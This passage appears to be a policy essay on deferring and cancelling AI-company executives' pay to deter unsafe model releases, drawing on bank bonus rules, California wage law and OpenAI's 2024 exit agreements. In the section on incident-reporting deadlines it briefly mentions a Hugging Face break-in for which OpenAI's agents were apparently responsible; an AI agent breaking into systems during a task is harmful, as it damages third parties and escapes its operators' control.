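A stock market listing gives staff another way to sell their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell alongside the company. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was also considering longer-than-usual lock-ups, the periods after a listing when insiders may not sell. But lock-ups exist to protect the share price, and they end on schedule even if a model has caused harm.

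### What Rule 10D-1 misses

Rule 10D-1, the American clawback requirement, applies to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It has also applied to SpaceX since its listing in June 2026 and to Anthropic since its listing on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

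The rule will rarely matter for AI harm because it applies only after a company corrects its accounts. If a company earns $10 billion from a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, accounts that report the $10 billion are still correct. They would be wrong if, for example, the company had left out a loss that it already knew was probable.

The rule also leaves out much of what AI companies pay. It covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so shares that vest because an employee stays are exempt. It would cover Musk's market-value target at SpaceX but not the Mars target. A research director who approves releases may fall outside the rule, because it covers only executive officers.

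A board can go further voluntarily. After Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023, Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to progress in security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus for the 2024 financial year and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The reduction was about 7% of his total pay of $79 million, which still rose sharply because of share awards. Microsoft's scheme covers cybersecurity rather than harm from AI models, and it adjusts bonuses before payment instead of holding them back for years. The main American AI bills rely on damages and prosecution rather than on executives' pay.

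### Whose pay, how much and for how long

Banks identify material risk-takers partly by how much they earn, which would work badly at an AI company. At a company with 4,000 staff, the top 0.3% of earners are 12 people. At OpenAI, that group might include star researchers who have no say over releases but leave out Altman. The UK's exemption for people earning up to £660,000 would also be of little use where share-based pay alone averages $1.5 million.

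A rule for AI companies should instead cover people according to what they can decide. That would include anyone who can approve, block or delay a release, choose the safety tests, or judge whether a model has passed. It should also cover the heads of security and of the teams that run the models, since much of the danger arises after release. At a large developer, this might come to a few dozen people.

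AI companies release models every few months, so holding back separate pay for each release would soon become unmanageable. It would be simpler to hold back part of each year's pay, as banks do, and let the company cancel it over any release that year. An executive who earned $4 million in shares in 2027 might receive $1.6 million on the normal schedule, while the company held back the other $2.4 million (60%).

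If the company released the held shares in four equal yearly parts from the end of 2027, it could still cancel $1.8 million after 18 months but only $600,000 after three and a half years. Releasing them all at the end of the fourth year would keep the full $2.4 million at risk until then. The second schedule works better for failures that emerge slowly, but it makes the executive wait longer, and very long deferral reduces care in the model by Hoffmann and colleagues. Four or five years therefore seems a reasonable limit for malus, and the company's own bond or insurance could cover harm that appears later.

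The executive should also have to promise not to hedge, as under the bank rules, because betting against the company becomes easy once its shares trade publicly.

Making decision-makers hold their shares would not be enough without a power to cancel them, because the share price can rise while outsiders suffer harm. Anthropic staff who kept their shares after the early 2026 sale saw the company's valuation rise from about $350 billion to more than $2 trillion before it fell back. People who expect gains like that may want a product released sooner, even if they cannot sell for four years.

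### Which events should cancel the pay

A company could cancel pay because a release caused serious harm, because someone ignored the company's safety tests, or because someone reported an incident late or falsely. Each trigger produces different mistakes.

| Trigger | Whom it may punish wrongly | What it misses | How staff could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Careful people who were unlucky | Careless people who were lucky | Hide the harm or dispute its cause |
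| Ignoring a failed safety test | People who correctly saw that the test was wrong | Dangers that nobody tested for | Run fewer or easier tests |
| Late or false incident report | People who reported quickly and got details wrong | Reckless releases that staff report honestly | Avoid looking for incidents |

Serious harm is the easiest of the three to recognise, but it is often weak evidence of whether any individual was careless. If 100 careful releases each have a 1% chance of a serious accident and 100 careless ones each have a 3% chance, then on average one careful release and three careless ones will have an accident. A quarter of the teams that lose their pay will have been careful, and 97 of the 100 careless teams will keep theirs.

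A trigger based on safety tests can work before anyone is hurt, but it gives managers a reason to weaken the tests. To prevent this, a regulator could require a minimum set of tests and make the company choose the pass marks before it sees the results. A manager who thinks a failed test is a false alarm could still go ahead, but would have to record the reasons and get someone outside the product team to agree.

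This trigger could also cover overconfidence directly. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support one of its main claims. A rule could put managers' pay at risk if they released a model after an outside reviewer reached such a conclusion, without first producing better evidence or withdrawing the claim, even if no accident followed. However, the reviewer might be wrong, and companies would look for lenient reviewers if they could choose their own.

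California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. In the Hugging Face case, a three-day deadline starting at the break-in would have put OpenAI's staff in breach before they knew that their agents were responsible. They would have met a deadline that started at discovery, but it would have given them less reason to investigate. One solution is to start the deadline when staff knew or should have known about the incident, though that leaves more room for argument.

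Combining the triggers may be best, so that serious harm freezes the deferred pay of everyone responsible for the release while an outsider investigates. The company would then cancel the pay only of those who ignored tests, made unsupported claims or misreported the incident. This protects careful people from bad luck, but it also protects a manager who followed every procedure and still badly misjudged the danger. The UK's "material error" ground might cover that manager.

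The board's independence affects whether it uses these powers. Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the directors. Directors chosen by the trust should find it easier to cancel a founder's pay than directors who owe their seats to the founder.

### Naming one person for each release

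Many people contribute to a model, so each can plausibly blame someone else. The UK had the same problem with its banks after 2008 and introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016. Every senior manager must have the regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped this in 2016, so the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take them.

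Regulators have applied the regime to a failed software launch. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier running the project.

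The regulator could identify the responsible person because the bank had already named one, but doing so took five years. Under the current four-year minimum, even the last part of a bonus for 2018 would have vested by then unless the bank had frozen it. An AI rule would need the same power to freeze pay, since an investigation could easily outlast the holding period.

Before each release of an AI model, the company would name one executive to sign a statement of the main risks and the evidence that the safeguards work. That executive could not check every test in person but would have to ask for the results, follow up on warnings and make sure that someone competent had looked for problems. A regulator would have to approve the people eligible to sign, so that the company could not give the job to a junior employee.

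Naming one person should not excuse everyone else. If a test engineer hid a failed result from the executive, the engineer should lose held pay and the executive might keep theirs. But if a rule cut the whole team's pay after any incident, everyone on the team would have a reason to keep it quiet and to pressure anyone who wanted to report it. A person who reports an incident promptly should therefore keep their held pay, unless they caused the harm deliberately.

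### Higher pay and departures

Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral reliably increases care when employees have good outside offers. AI researchers often have such offers, since Anthropic competes for them with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Walker reports in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers rose more than 30% in a year. Founders differ because competing offers have little effect on what they earn. Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Reuters that founders can live off the shares they already own.

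The prediction also depends on features of banking that AI companies may lack, such as shareholders who expect a government rescue. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their main results would hold without that expectation, as long as whoever designs the contract has different goals from society's. That condition could apply to an AI developer whose accidents mostly hurt strangers. But in the model, the evidence of a manager's care is whether the bank survives, and an AI company can survive an accident that does great harm to others. The better predictions therefore depend on finding a trigger that is as informative about managers' care as a bank's failure is.

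Staff would probably ask for more money. Total pay at UK banks rose about 3% more for staff whose deferral period increased, and 3% of $1.5 million is $45,000. For 100 people, that comes to $4.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's $7 billion share purchase. The increase could be larger at AI companies, because shares make up so much of their staff's pay and staff are used to selling them early. Companies might also replace shares with higher salaries. A rule that covered a percentage of total pay above a threshold would make that harder.

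Departures are a more serious worry than cost. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so a researcher there can easily move to a company the rule does not cover or start a new one. The old employer should still hold the pay it has already deferred, but the rule would not apply to what the researcher earns next. Developers abroad could also offer pay that is not subject to the rule, and the UK has already shortened the deferral period for bankers' pay, partly to compete with other countries. Limiting the rule to people who control releases would reduce the risk of departures, since it would not cover most researchers.

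A new employer might also buy out the held shares, and a safeguard like the UK's 2017 rule on buy-outs works only if it covers both the old and new employers.

### Limits on taking back wages

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and California law makes malus much safer than clawback. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid, and employees generally cannot waive that protection.

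Employers have more legal freedom to withhold shares that an employee has not yet earned. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had agreed to take part of his pay in shares that he would lose if he resigned within two years. He resigned early, and the California Supreme Court held that Citigroup owed him nothing for the shares because he had not met the condition for earning them. An AI company could state, when it grants shares, that employees earn them only if no trigger occurs during the holding period.

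The law is less clear about what a company may do with vested shares. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that share options did not count as wages under section 221, but a state court might treat other kinds of equity differently. Congress could override state wage law for AI companies. Unless it does, a company would be wise to hold the shares until the risk has passed instead of relying on getting them back. It would also need employees' consent to add new conditions to shares already granted.

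### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can misuse the power to cancel equity, as OpenAI showed. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

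Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back equity. The company could also exclude former employees from its share sales, which would have left them unable to turn their equity into cash. Within days OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

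The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, and it affected some of the staff who knew most about the company's safety work. Holding back pay under a safety rule would give a company the same kind of power unless the law limited its use. The contract should list every ground for cancelling the pay, and should not include criticism, resignation or reports to regulators. Someone independent should decide disputed cases, and former employees should be able to sell released shares on the same terms as current employees.

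Malus can also protect whistleblowers. In 2018 UK regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and the bank cut his 2016 bonus by £500,000. A rule for AI companies could likewise permit cancelling a manager's deferred pay for retaliating against an employee who raises a safety concern.
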